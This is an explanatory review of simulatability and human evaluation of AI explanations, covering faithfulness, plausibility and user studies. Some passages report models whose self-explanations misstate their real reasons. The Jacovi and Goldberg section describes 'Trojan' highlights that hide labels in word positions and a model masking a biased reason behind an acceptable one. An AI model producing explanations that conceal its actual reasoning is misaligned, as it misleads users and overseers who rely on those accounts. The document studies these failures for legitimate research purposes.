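# Simulatability and the human evaluation of AI explanations

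## What does it mean for a person to be able to simulate a model?

Simulatability is the degree to which a person can predict what an AI model will output. Researchers use it to test understanding, reasoning that someone who knows how a system works can predict what it will do with a given input. The same test applies to explanations. An explanation can describe a model accurately and still mislead its reader, and asking the reader to predict the model's outputs is one way to detect this.

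*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with birds. A person asks a language model whether eagles can fly, and the model answers yes, explaining that "all birds can fly". The person now has a mental model of the system, a picture of how it behaves, and can use it to predict answers to new questions. If the next question is whether penguins can fly, the person will expect another yes. That answer would be false, but the person's task is to predict what the model will say, whether or not it is true. The model may well answer no, because its first answer need not have come from a rule about birds.

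Newer systems show the same gap on harder questions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a traffic dilemma in which driving on kills four men and swerving kills four women. The model chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

### Kinds of explanation

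The remark about birds is a self-explanation, a language model's own account in words of why it gave an answer. A model can write this account after it answers, or it can first write out steps, called its reasoning text or chain of thought, and then answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats the two as separate forms.

Researchers produce most other kinds of explanation by applying a procedure to the explained model, the model whose behaviour they want to explain. A feature attribution scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. For "Can eagles fly?" it might give "eagles" a high score and "can" a low one. LIME, one of the best-known methods, gets its scores by sampling altered versions of the input, recording the model's output for each, and fitting a simple linear formula to the results. A saliency map shows a feature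 attribution as a heatmap over an image. On a photograph of an eagle, the heatmap might be brightest around the wings.

A prototype explanation points to a known case that resembles the new one. Hase and Bansal (2020) built a version for text and tables in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. Their model gives an input the class of the stored case nearest to it in the model's internal representation, and the reader sees that case. A concept-based explanation describes the model's computation through concepts that people have names for, such as "teeth" or "striped", or perhaps "feathered" for the eagle.

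### Two senses of the word

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) used "simulatability" for a property of the model as a whole. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. A one-line program that answers yes whenever the animal is a bird easily meets this definition, but a large language model does not, no matter what explanation accompanies it.

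Lipton concluded that no type of model is simulatable just because of its type. A linear formula with thousands of terms or a very deep decision tree can be harder to work through than a compact neural network, even though linear formulas and decision trees had a reputation for being easy to understand. He also noticed that a person could compute a tree's individual outputs without grasping the whole tree, since it may have far too many branches to take in while the path that one input follows from root to leaf stays short.

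This sense is still in use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) adopts it and therefore limits the depth of its trees. How to measure simulatability with people is less settled. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that no specific protocol exists. Its study asked people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and counted the correct answers.

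The second sense goes back to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which proposed experiments in which a person has to arrive at the model's output but need not reproduce the calculation. A person can have either ability without the other. Somebody with a calculator could work out what a fifty-term formula gives for one input and still not understand how it behaves in general. A person who has used the same spam filter for years may predict it rather well without ever having seen a parameter. For neural networks, only the second sense is of practical use. Researchers use the word in this sense both for a model, meaning how well people predict it, and for an explanation, meaning how much it improves their predictions.

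Researchers ask for these predictions in two ways. In forward simulation, the person is given an input and predicts the model's output. For example, a participant might study a batch of the model's answers about animals, with explanations, and then predict its answer to a new question about ostriches. In counterfactual simulation, as in the penguin question, the person first sees an input and the model's output for it, and then predicts the output for a changed version of that input.

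Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a more demanding counterfactual task, in which participants say what would have to change in the input for the model to give a different output. For the eagle question, that means naming an animal that would get a no. Hase and Bansal instead had participants predict the model's output on inputs that the experimenters had already edited, because this is easier to run at scale, and later work has largely followed them. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) formalizes the current task. Let x be the original input, y the model's answer, e the explanation and x′ the changed input. A predictor P makes a first guess P(x, y, x′) without the explanation and a second guess P(x, y, e, x′) with it. The explanation's contribution is the difference in accuracy between the two guesses, provided that the experimenters have set suitable controls.

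### Faithful, plausible, simulatable

Simulatability is related to two older terms, faithfulness and plausibility, and people often confuse the three. Most later papers cite the definitions in Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, regardless of whether it is faithful or whether the model was right.

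It is easy to produce an explanation that is faithful but doesn't make the model simulatable. Chen and colleagues give the example of the model's raw weights. A printout of these billions of numbers is a complete and accurate account of why a model answered yes about eagles, since the model used them to compute its answer, but no reader could use it to predict the answer about penguins. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a less extreme example with two heatmaps for one photograph of a dog. One marks the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Even if both correctly show where the network gets its information, a reader can't learn from them what the network does with that information.

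Rudin also gives the reverse case. A model that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again might rely on age and criminal history but not on race. In the American data she describes, age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an explanation that attributes the model's predictions to race could match its outputs fairly often. A reader who believed that explanation would predict the model's outputs with some success but be wrong about how it works. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) proved in *How do I fool you?* that even an explanation that agrees with the model on every output can hide which features the model uses.

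An explanation can be plausible without being faithful when it comes from a component that learned to sound right. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a separate text generator learns from explanations written by people and then supplies reasons for another component's decisions. Its sentences will resemble good human reasons, but nothing ties them to the decision. An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. Suppose a model answers yes to every question of the form "Can X fly?" because such questions usually had that answer in its training data. A plain statement of this would be a faithful explanation, but most people would find it a poor reason to believe that eagles can fly. It would still let them predict the model's answer to the next such question, so an explanation can support simulatability without being plausible.

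An explanation can be plausible without making the model simulatable, as a real example from Chen and colleagues shows. They asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It answered yes, explaining that the sandwich contains bacon and that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. The facts are correct and the argument is coherent. A reader would expect GPT-4 to also answer yes when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered no.

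Researchers disagree about how closely simulatability and faithfulness are related. Chen and colleagues call simulatability a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a person rather than any trained model. Hong and Roth (2026) repeat this in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, but they mainly ask whether explanations that are not strictly faithful can still help people predict a model, which assumes the two are at least partly separate. Mayne and colleagues link the two more closely. They hold that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model behaves on related inputs, and they treat a perfect predictive score as perfect faithfulness.

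Jacovi and Goldberg would object to part of this, because they want human judgement kept out of the measurement of faithfulness altogether. They argue that people who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need an explanation. This is a strong argument against asking people to rate explanations, but it is weaker against prediction tests, which score participants by comparing their predictions with the model's actual output, regardless of their opinion of the explanation.

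Rudin's example of the defendant is a bigger difficulty because it shows that a reader can predict a model's outputs from a false account of its process. But whether the predictions keep succeeding depends on the test inputs. If two defendants have the same age and record and differ only in race, the explanation implies that the outputs may differ, but the model returns the same output for both. Ordinary cases, where the features vary together, would not reveal the error. So good predictions are evidence of faithfulness to the extent that the test inputs separately vary the factors that the explanation might have confused. Bad predictions are weaker evidence against it, because people may be unable to use a faithful explanation, as with the weights.

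### Three levels of evaluation

A simulation test is one way to evaluate an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluation methods into three levels, according to who takes part and what they do.

At the most realistic level, called application-grounded evaluation, experts use the system in their real work, such as diagnosing patients, and researchers check whether explanations help them catch more errors. A sensible comparison is how much a human colleague's explanations would have helped. This is the only level that directly tests whether an explanation serves its purpose. However, it takes up experts' time, and the results apply to the task tested, so success on a hospital ward is little evidence that explanations would help with loan decisions. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, reports that researchers in that field rarely attempt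 this kind of evaluation.

Success on the real task also does not show that the explanations were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the odd ones, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would have no connection with how the system reached its outputs. Sun uses a separate term, "utility", for whether an explanation helps people achieve their goal.

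Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that laypeople can do it. Forward and counterfactual simulation belong here. Lay participants are cheaper and more numerous than experts, and the experimenter can control the conditions, for example by setting a time limit to see which explanations people grasp quickly. A simplified task cannot establish that a specialist working on a real case with real consequences would benefit in the same way. Results also depend heavily on the question participants are asked. Doshi-Velez and Kim list a forced choice between two explanations alongside the simulation tasks, but this choice measures plausibility, since a participant can pick the better-sounding explanation without learning anything about the model.

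The third level, functionally-grounded evaluation, replaces people with a formal quantity, such as the number of features in a formula or the depth of a tree. It also includes automatic checks of faithfulness, such as deleting the words that an attribution ranks highest to see whether the output changes. These measures are fast and repeatable, and they suit methods that are too immature for a human trial or cases where a trial would be unethical. But they are useful only to the extent that they track human understanding, and Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend them mainly for kinds of model that have already done well in experiments with people. A researcher who assumes that trees are readable and competes to build a better one has not first tested that assumption with people.

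### How often researchers involve people

By one count, very few papers on explainable AI include any human evaluation. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a professional librarian to search Scopus, a large research database, and found 18,254 papers with keywords about explainable or interpretable AI. Of these, 253 also had terms in the title or abstract that suggested human testing. The team read those papers, set aside 16 as off topic, and found some form of human evaluation in 128 of the remaining 237 (54%). Those 128 papers make up 0.7% of the whole collection.

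The 0.7% is almost certainly too low. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it missed papers that described their experiment only in the body. An abstract also had to contain "human", "human-subject", "user" or "end-user" just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The list did not include "study" or "participants", so the search would have missed an abstract that announced "a user study with 40 participants", about the most common way to describe such work, unless it also contained a matching phrase. The search also left out workshop papers and anything not in English.

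The total of 18,254 is also a problem because it includes papers that make no claim about human readers. For example, a chemist may use an attribution method to learn which property of a molecule matters, and can check the answer in the laboratory. Suh and colleagues acknowledge such cases but think they are a small minority. They respond to the general worry about their search terms by saying that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%.

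Other counts suggest the error could be larger than that. Suh and colleagues cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues, which found that about one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences evaluated with users. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviews one much narrower field and includes 121 human studies from 100 articles, so a total of 128 papers for all of explainable AI seems too low. The 0.7% is best read as a minimum. Even if the true figure is nearer to one in five, most papers that offer an explanation method have never tested it on people.

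The quality of the human studies is also a concern. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. According to Suh and colleagues, many papers evaluated their method only by asking participants whether they found it explainable, yes or no, or whether they preferred it to an obviously worse alternative. These questions measure plausibility, and participants could answer them without predicting anything about the model.

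## How do people draw conclusions about a model from an explanation?

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 publications from psychology and philosophy on how people explain things to each other, because he thought that most AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He concentrated on everyday explanations of why a particular thing happened, which is the kind a person wants when they ask why a model gave a certain answer. Miller concluded that these explanations are contrastive, selective, causal rather than statistical, and social.

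An explanation is contrastive if it gives the reason one thing happened instead of another. Miller calls the alternative the foil. One argument for contrastive explanations is that the same "why" question has different correct answers depending on the foil. Suppose a model labels a photograph "husky". Someone who expected "wolf" and someone who expected "cat" might ask the same question, but the first needs to know what separates huskies from wolves, and the second what separates huskies from cats. Rudin's two heatmaps, for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", looked alike, so they don't show why a model would choose one label over the other. An explanation that named a feature found in huskies but not in wolves would be contrastive for the person who expected "wolf".

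People rarely want every cause of an event. They pick one or two, and cognitive biases influence the choice. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told participants in an experiment about a man who died in a car crash on his way home. In one version he had taken an unusual route, and in another he had left work at an unusual time. When participants imagined how he might have survived, they mostly changed whatever had been unusual, although many other changes would have worked just as well. Readers of a feature attribution with fifty scores have to make this selection themselves, and may not pick the features that most influenced the model. A list of the three highest-scoring features at least bases the selection on the scores.

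Miller argues that a statistical generalisation does not satisfy people unless it comes with a cause. Tversky and Kahneman's taxi problem shows a related preference. Participants judge whether a cab in an accident was green or blue. Most ignore the figure when told that 85% of the city's cabs are green, but they take it into account when told that green cabs are involved in 85% of the city's cab accidents, presumably because this suggests that the green company's drivers are careless. A bank that tells an applicant "most people with your profile default" gives her a generalisation without a cause. "Your missed payments raised the predicted risk" names a cause, but only of the model's output, since missed payments may not be what causes people to default.

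Miller's remaining conclusion is that explanations are social. The explainer adapts them to what the other person already seems to believe, usually in a conversation. A heatmap doesn't adapt to what its reader knows, but a chatbot that answers follow-up questions comes closer to an ordinary conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice pointed out that listeners expect speakers to say as much as is needed and nothing irrelevant, so they also draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. Readers seem to fill gaps in AI explanations too. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found that participants over-interpreted information that the explanations had left unspecified.

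Nearly all of this evidence comes from people explaining things to people, and much of it concerns what they expect or find satisfying. An explanation could meet all of Miller's criteria and still be merely plausible. His findings also don't show how to predict what a particular reader will conclude from a particular explanation.

### Projecting one's own beliefs onto the AI

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, proposed a theory that numerically predicts what people conclude about a model from a saliency map. It assumes that people reason about an AI system much as they reason about another person. When people know nothing about someone's preferences, they tend to start by assuming that person is like them. Older evidence also suggests that people treat computers as social agents and even attribute personalities to them. The theory therefore predicts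 that, before seeing any explanation, people expect the AI to give the answer they would give themselves, which Yang and colleagues call belief projection.

The reader then sees the saliency map and compares it with the maps they would have drawn to justify each possible answer. In one trial, participants had to say whether the AI had labelled an image "toaster" or "quill". Without the map they leaned towards "toaster", but with it they became confident, correctly, that the AI had chosen "quill". According to the theory, this happened because the map looked more like the one they would have drawn for a quill.

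Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, combines the two steps. Let x be the image, c a label that the AI may have chosen and e the saliency map. The reader's belief after seeing the map is

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) · P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) · P(c′ | x)

Here P(c | x) is the prior, the reader's belief before seeing the map. The likelihood, p(e | c, x), is the probability that the reader would have produced map e to explain label c. The sum over all labels c′ under consideration makes the beliefs add up to one.

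The likelihood depends on how similar the AI's map is to the reader's own. If e_c is the map that the reader would draw for label c, then

p(e | c, x) = λ · exp(−λ · (1 − sim(e, e_c)))

This form comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that people generalise less from one thing to another as the two become less alike, and that the decline is roughly exponential. The decay rate λ sets how steep the decline is, and it is the only number in the theory that the researchers had to fit to data. For the similarity they used cosine similarity:

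sim(e, e_c) = Σ eᵢ · e_c,ᵢ / (√Σ eᵢ² · √Σ e_c,ᵢ²)

where i runs over the pixels. The top of the fraction is large when both maps are bright in the same places, and the bottom corrects for overall brightness. Two maps with the same pattern score 1 and two maps with no bright pixels in common score 0.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a reader's prior is 0.7 for toaster and 0.3 for quill. The AI's map has a similarity of 0.2 to the map the reader would draw for a toaster and 0.8 to the one for a quill, and λ is 4. The likelihood for toaster is 4 · exp(−3.2), about 0.16, and for quill it is 4 · exp(−0.8), about 1.80. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.11 for toaster and 0.54 for quill, so the reader now assigns a probability of 0.54 / 0.65, or about 0.83, to the AI having chosen quill.

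With two labels, the odds in favour of quill are the prior odds multiplied by exp(λ · (similarity to quill map − similarity to toaster map)). Only the difference between the two similarities matters, so a blurry map that overlaps equally with both drawings leaves the reader's belief unchanged, however faithful the map is. In the invented example, the difference has to exceed about 0.21 before the reader switches from toaster to quill.

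### The test of the theory

Yang and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and analyses, recording them before they collected the data. They used 89 images and the image classifier ResNet-50, which had classified 30 of them correctly and 59 incorrectly. For each image, participants judged which of two labels the AI had picked. One was the true label, and the other was the AI's wrong answer or, when the AI had been right, a label it often confused with the true one. A control group of 41 people saw only the images, and 46 others also saw saliency maps. Separate groups, with 65 and 72 people after exclusions, marked the regions they considered important for the true label or the alternative.

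The control group's answers served as the prior, and the averaged drawings served as the maps a reader would have drawn. The control group chose the true label 73% of the time. This fits belief projection, because people find these images easy and would expect the AI to get them right too.

Saliency maps helped people identify the AI's label when it was wrong. According to the researchers' regression, people in the control group identified the mistaken label about 33% of the time, and people who saw the maps did so about 47% of the time. When the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 86% to 83%. The researchers' explanation is that a mistaken AI has usually relied on a part of the image that people would not have chosen, and the map shows this. But an AI can also rely on an odd region and still be right, and then the map wrongly makes people suspect a mistake. Accuracy fell on 33 of the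 89 images. Even with the maps, participants did slightly worse than chance on the AI's mistakes, so the maps were far from eliminating belief projection.

The theory's predicted accuracy for each image had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's actual accuracy. This analysis was not preregistered. The theory also starts with the control group's real answers to the same images, so some of the agreement must come from those answers and not from the comparison of maps. A fairer measure of the comparison step is how much worse the predictions become without it. To measure this, Yang and colleagues fitted λ on 88 images, predicted the remaining one, and repeated this for every image.

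The full theory had a lower mean squared error than three weaker variants. The variant that kept only the prior had an error 0.014 higher, so comparing the maps improved the predictions. Another variant replaced cosine similarity with the sum of the differences between pixels. Its error was only 0.005 higher, so this cruder measure still captured roughly two thirds of the improvement over the prior alone. In the last variant, the likelihood did not fall steadily as the maps became less alike, and the error was 0.015 higher, about as bad as ignoring the map. The results supported all six preregistered hypotheses, including these three comparisons.

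The theory uses averaged drawings, so it describes a typical reader rather than any one person. It doesn't account for learning, although a reader who keeps finding out what the AI chose would surely stop relying on their first impression. It also needs new drawings for every set of images, which is expensive, and the researchers tested it only on images with two possible labels. They say that text and tables would need other measures of similarity, and that predicting labels is quite different from practical work such as finding a model's faults.

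### Strategies for reading scores and rules

Two papers from 2026 model how people use explanations of predictions made from tabular data, and both give learning a central role. *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) began with a study in which 20 students thought aloud while predicting a model's outputs from five attributes, such as the alcohol and acidity of a wine. Some students saw which label each attribute pushed towards and how strongly. Others saw how strongly an attribute supported the model's output, but not the label itself or any evidence against it.

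Students who saw which label each attribute supported all took roughly the same approach, judging from the bars which label had more support in total and usually starting with the longest ones. Those who saw only the strengths used several strategies. Some worked out from earlier cases which label each attribute had supported, then added up the scores. Others looked at the attributes with the highest scores and tried to remember a wine with similar values. A few looked for patterns in the scores and ignored the wine's values, which is a mistake because how much an attribute matters depends on its value. Some students found the explanation confusing and stopped using it. They went back to watching the attributes they thought mattered in general, as people with no explanation did.

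Rawshan and colleagues turned each strategy into a small program with a memory. In its basic form, the program compares a new case with cases it has seen before and favours the label of the most similar ones. A remembered case has the weight

S = exp(−α · d + A)

where d is its distance from the new case, α is the reader's sensitivity to distance, and A falls as the memory gets older. This is the same exponential decline with dissimilarity as in the theory of Yang and colleagues, but here the reader compares the new case with past cases and not with an imagined explanation. With the rate of forgetting that the researchers chose, a case seen four times as long ago counts half as much.

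They then collected predictions from 335 people online, after excluding another 165 who failed a comprehension check, and looked for the strategy that best matched each person's answers. Among people who saw only the strengths, 37 to 39%, depending on the dataset, seemed to work out directions and add up the scores. Another 22 to 35% seemed to ignore the explanation. About 14% of all participants seemed to be guessing. These strategies are inferred from people's answers, since nobody reported one in this larger study.

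People who saw the direction of the scores predicted better than people who had never seen an explanation. That alone isn't strong evidence of understanding, because adding up the signed bars more or less gives the answer. People who had practised with explanations still generally predicted better after the explanations were removed, which is more informative. But only 32 to 65% of those who had practised with signed scores kept adding up scores from memory, and the rest went back to watching a few attributes.

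The programs matched groups of people closely, with a correlation of 0.988 between simulated and human accuracy. The results for individuals were more mixed. The programs gave people's actual answers a higher probability than three standard machine learning models did, but they also have more adjustable parameters. On the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, they did worse than two of the three models for signed scores and only slightly better elsewhere.

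In *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), the same researchers compared two formats for explaining a whole model. One was a list of weights to multiply by each attribute and add up, and the other was a small decision tree. Besides forward simulation, participants did the harder counterfactual task of changing one attribute to flip the model's output.

In think-aloud sessions with 24 students, the team found seven strategies. In forward simulation, people given the tree followed it from the top, while people given weights did rough arithmetic or went by an impression such as "width is high, and width points to Type 1". The counterfactual task required them to reason backwards. One student saw that the total was 290 and the weight for height was 90, and calculated that height had to fall by a little over three. Others moved an attribute past a threshold in the tree, and some repeated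 an earlier change whether or not it suited the new case.

The resulting model, CoXAM, assumes that people value a strategy by its expected accuracy minus γ times its expected duration, where γ represents how much the person minds spending time. This explains why people might choose a less accurate strategy if it is faster. Simulated participants who saw both formats for wine usually followed the tree, even though adding up impressions was slightly more accurate, because the tree took about 9 seconds and the impressions took 11.

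In a study with 340 people, participants found the tree hard to remember. On the mushroom data, they predicted the model's output correctly 78.7% of the time with the tree on screen and 63.9% of the time without it. People who had learned the weights did about equally well whether or not the weights were on screen. Trees worked better for the mushroom data when people could see the explanation, and weights worked better for the wine data when they could not, so neither format was better overall. The counterfactual task was harder. On the wine data, people succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with trees. CoXAM's accuracy correlated with people's at 0.91 for forward simulation but only 0.72 for the counterfactual task, so it accounts less well for backwards reasoning.

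Rawshan and colleagues replaced labels such as "poisonous" with neutral ones to reduce the influence of what participants already knew. This makes learning easier to study, but it removes much of what a reader could project onto the AI, and Yang and colleagues start from that projection. A real loan officer presumably starts with expectations about borrowers and adjusts them case by case. Neither line of work has tested projection and learning together. The strategies also come from students, and the researchers say that experts might reason differently. They add that simulated readers should be used to suggest hypotheses for studies with people, not to replace those studies.

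### The illusion of explanatory depth

People who use these strategies may not know how well they work. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes how readers generalise from an explanation of a single output to unsupported beliefs about the whole model. One reason it gives is the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how something works in more detail than they do.

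*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil first demonstrated the illusion in 2002. Participants rated their understanding of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the mechanisms. People overestimated their knowledge less when asked about film plots, facts such as capital cities, and procedures such as cooking pasta.

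A possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can be a question about either. Someone pairing a phone with a speaker usually wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. In the same way, a person who knows what information a credit model uses may feel that they know how it combines that information.

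Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether AI explanations produce this illusion. Participants played private lenders who saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with a predicted risk of default. The explanations came from SHAP, a feature attribution method that divides the difference between the actual output and an average output among the features. The average predicted risk was 32%, and for one applicant, having three or more dependents lowered the risk by 7 percentage points. The display followed Miller's advice by putting cases side by side for contrast, leaving out effects smaller than one percentage point, and letting people try out made-up applicants.

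In an online study, 107 people rated their understanding of a model at 4.33 out of 7 on average before seeing any explanation and 4.75 after exploring the explanations. They then wrote down how they thought the model worked and answered eight questions about its outputs. They got 2.66 right on average, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. After they saw their results, their average rating dropped to 3.64. Another 40 people did a similar study with a moderator present. They got 2.85 questions right on average, and their average rating fell from 4.60 to 3.73.

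Chromik and colleagues conclude that the illusion applies to AI explanations, but their moderated study supports this better than their online study. In the moderated study, ratings fell to 3.95 as soon as people had tried to write an explanation, just as in the original experiments. In the online study, neither writing nor answering the questions significantly lowered the ratings. They fell only when people learned how badly they had done, which would make almost anyone less confident. Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to move back towards the average, is a less likely explanation. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that it accounts for some of the related Dunning–Kruger effect, but Chromik and colleagues averaged over all participants rather than singling out those who had started with high ratings.

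The questions were also hard. Six of the eight asked participants to place the predicted risk in one of five bands, and on average people missed by only a little over one band. So they had learned something, but less than their ratings suggested. This gap is a problem for the many studies that measure understanding by asking people whether they understand. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, participants found explanations easiest when they understood the stated content well and the unstated content poorly.

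## How can an accurate explanation still mislead its reader?

Readers can misunderstand the output of an interpretation method even when the method meets every criterion its designers set. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) helps describe this problem by splitting an explanation into evidence and interpretation. Evidence is information taken from the model, such as a set of numbers, and an interpretation is a claim about the role that information plays in the model's decision. Numbers mean nothing by themselves, so on this account only the interpretation can be faithful or unfaithful.

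Attention weights, for example, are numbers in many language models that set how much each input word contributes to a later step of the computation. Researchers often read them as each word's importance to the output. According to Rizzo and colleagues, later experiments disproved that reading, although the weights are part of the computation. Someone who sees the weights as a heatmap over a sentence will probably still read them as importance.

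### What technical tests check

A deletion test removes the highest-scoring parts of an input first. If the scores are right, the model's output should change quickly. An insertion test starts from an empty input and adds the highest-scoring parts first. In a version that takes more computation, researchers delete the highest-scoring parts from the training data and train the model again. They retrain it because a model that has never seen blanked-out images may fail on them just because they look strange.

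In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list several weaknesses of these tests. The results depend on the predicted class and on what replaces the deleted parts of the input, and different versions of the test can give conflicting results for the same explanation. Some researchers instead build artificial data in which they know which part of each input determines its label, and measure how much of that part the explanation highlights. But a model can reach high accuracy on such data by using something else in the input, and an explanation that correctly shows this then gets a low score.

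Other tests replace the model's learned weights with random numbers and produce the heatmap again. If it hardly changes, it can't depend on what the model learned. Researchers can also prove that a method has certain formal properties. SHAP has three: its scores plus a baseline add up to the model's output, a feature missing from the input scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

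All of these tests use a model, an input and a set of scores, but no reader. A heatmap would get the same deletion score even if its colours made everyone mistake the least important regions for the most important. The formal properties don't prevent misreading either. In the loan study by Chromik and colleagues, SHAP's properties guaranteed that one applicant's scores added up correctly, but a reader who saw that having dependents had lowered this applicant's risk could still conclude that it lowers every applicant's risk.

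### Aligned faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that an explanation must be accurate and must also convey causes in the way its reader assumes. They start from explanations of human behaviour, which combine a chain of causes with beliefs and goals that the listener attributes to the person. People make such attributions so readily that participants in a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel ascribed emotions and intentions to simple moving shapes. Similarly, a user who sees a translation program always give "doctor" a masculine form may conclude that the program believes all doctors are men.

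When people explain themselves, the listener can often guess the purpose behind the steps. A model's process need not resemble human thought, so an accurate list of its steps can lead readers to infer purposes that play no part in the process. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation aligned if the model behaves as the explanation leads readers to assume. Aligned faithfulness requires an explanation to be both accurate and aligned.

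Neural module networks answer a question by chaining together small networks with names that describe their jobs, such as "count". The chain describes the computation exactly, but some researchers have called it unfaithful when a module didn't do what its name suggested. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the chain is faithful but the names mislead readers about what the modules do.

### Highlighted words as a summary or as evidence

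Their main case is a text classifier with two parts. A selector picks some of the words in a text, and a predictor sees only those words and outputs a label. If x is the text and h is a mask with a 1 for each selected word and a 0 for every other word, then

h = m_s(x) and m(x) = m_p(h ⊙ x)

where m_s is the selector, m_p is the predictor, and ⊙ keeps the selected words and blanks out the rest. Researchers accept the highlighted words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably had no other input.

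Readers can take the highlight as a summary, containing the most informative words, chosen before there was any answer. They can also take it as evidence, containing words that support an answer the model had already reached. It can't be evidence for a decision the predictor had already made, because the selector runs first. It may not be a summary either, because training rewards the selector for choosing words that lead to the correct label. The selector may therefore learn to classify the text itself and then pass on words that will make the predictor output the same label.

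A highlight can encode the answer in a form that readers would not suspect, which Jacovi and Goldberg call a Trojan explanation. For instance, the selector might highlight words near the beginning of positive reviews and near the end of negative ones. The highlight would still count as faithful even if the predictor got the label from the position of the words and ignored their meaning.

To see whether this could happen in practice, they trained a separate classifier to guess the outputs of existing systems of this kind from the mask alone, without any words. On film reviews, where random guessing gives 50%, the classifier was right 69% of the time for one system and 54% for another. On news articles in four categories, it was right 35 to 42% of the time, against 25% for guessing. In one case on another dataset, it did no better than chance. These results don't prove that the predictors used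 the positions, because positive and negative reviews might state their verdicts in different places. Jacovi and Goldberg claim only that nothing prevents a predictor from using such signals.

A highlight can also hide the real reason for a label behind an acceptable one. In one hypothetical example, a film review reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The part of the model that selects the highlight has learned that "Iran" tends to appear in negative reviews, so it chooses a negative label. But it has also learned to imitate highlights made by people, who would avoid giving that reason, so it highlights "disappointed" instead. The reader concludes that the model gave too much weight to one mild complaint, when in fact changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the label positive. Requiring highlights to look more sensible would not help, since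 "disappointed" already looks sensible.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose changing the order of the steps so that the highlight is evidence for the label. The predictor first labels the full text, the selector then picks words, and a final check confirms that the predictor gives the same label to those words alone. This rules out hidden messages from the selector, since the label no longer depends on the selector. But the check shows only that the words are enough to produce the label. "Disappointed" could pass the check even if the predictor had labelled the full review negative because of "Iran". The highlight would then be some evidence for the label, but a reader who took it as the reason for the label would be wrong.

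### What an explanation leaves unsaid

In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) extended the argument to other kinds of explanation. They call an explanation successful if it gives the reader a coherent mental model, one that further examples of the AI's behaviour don't contradict. To find where a method might fail, they compare folk concepts of behaviour, the everyday ideas people use to understand why someone did something, with what the method communicates.

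They illustrate these concepts with a self-driving car that hits a wall. The car was doing 50 km/h in a 20 km/h zone because debris on its camera had made it misread a sign, and it then went over a bump it could not detect. The misread speed limit is the car's internal representation, meaning how its software modelled the world. The sign and the debris are representation causes, because they led to the misreading. The bump is an external cause, because it contributed to the crash without affecting the representation. A contrast case is an alternative in which one of these things differs, such as the same drive with a clean camera. If an explanation omits any relevant part of this account, readers may fill it in incorrectly.

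Suppose a classifier labels the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and a feature attribution marks "Mexican" as the influential word. The attribution gives the reader a representation cause, but it doesn't show what the word represented in the classifier or which replacement would have changed the output. One reader might think the country matters and imagine "Best Indian I've ever had!" as the alternative, while another might think the type of food matters and imagine "Best fish I've ever had!"

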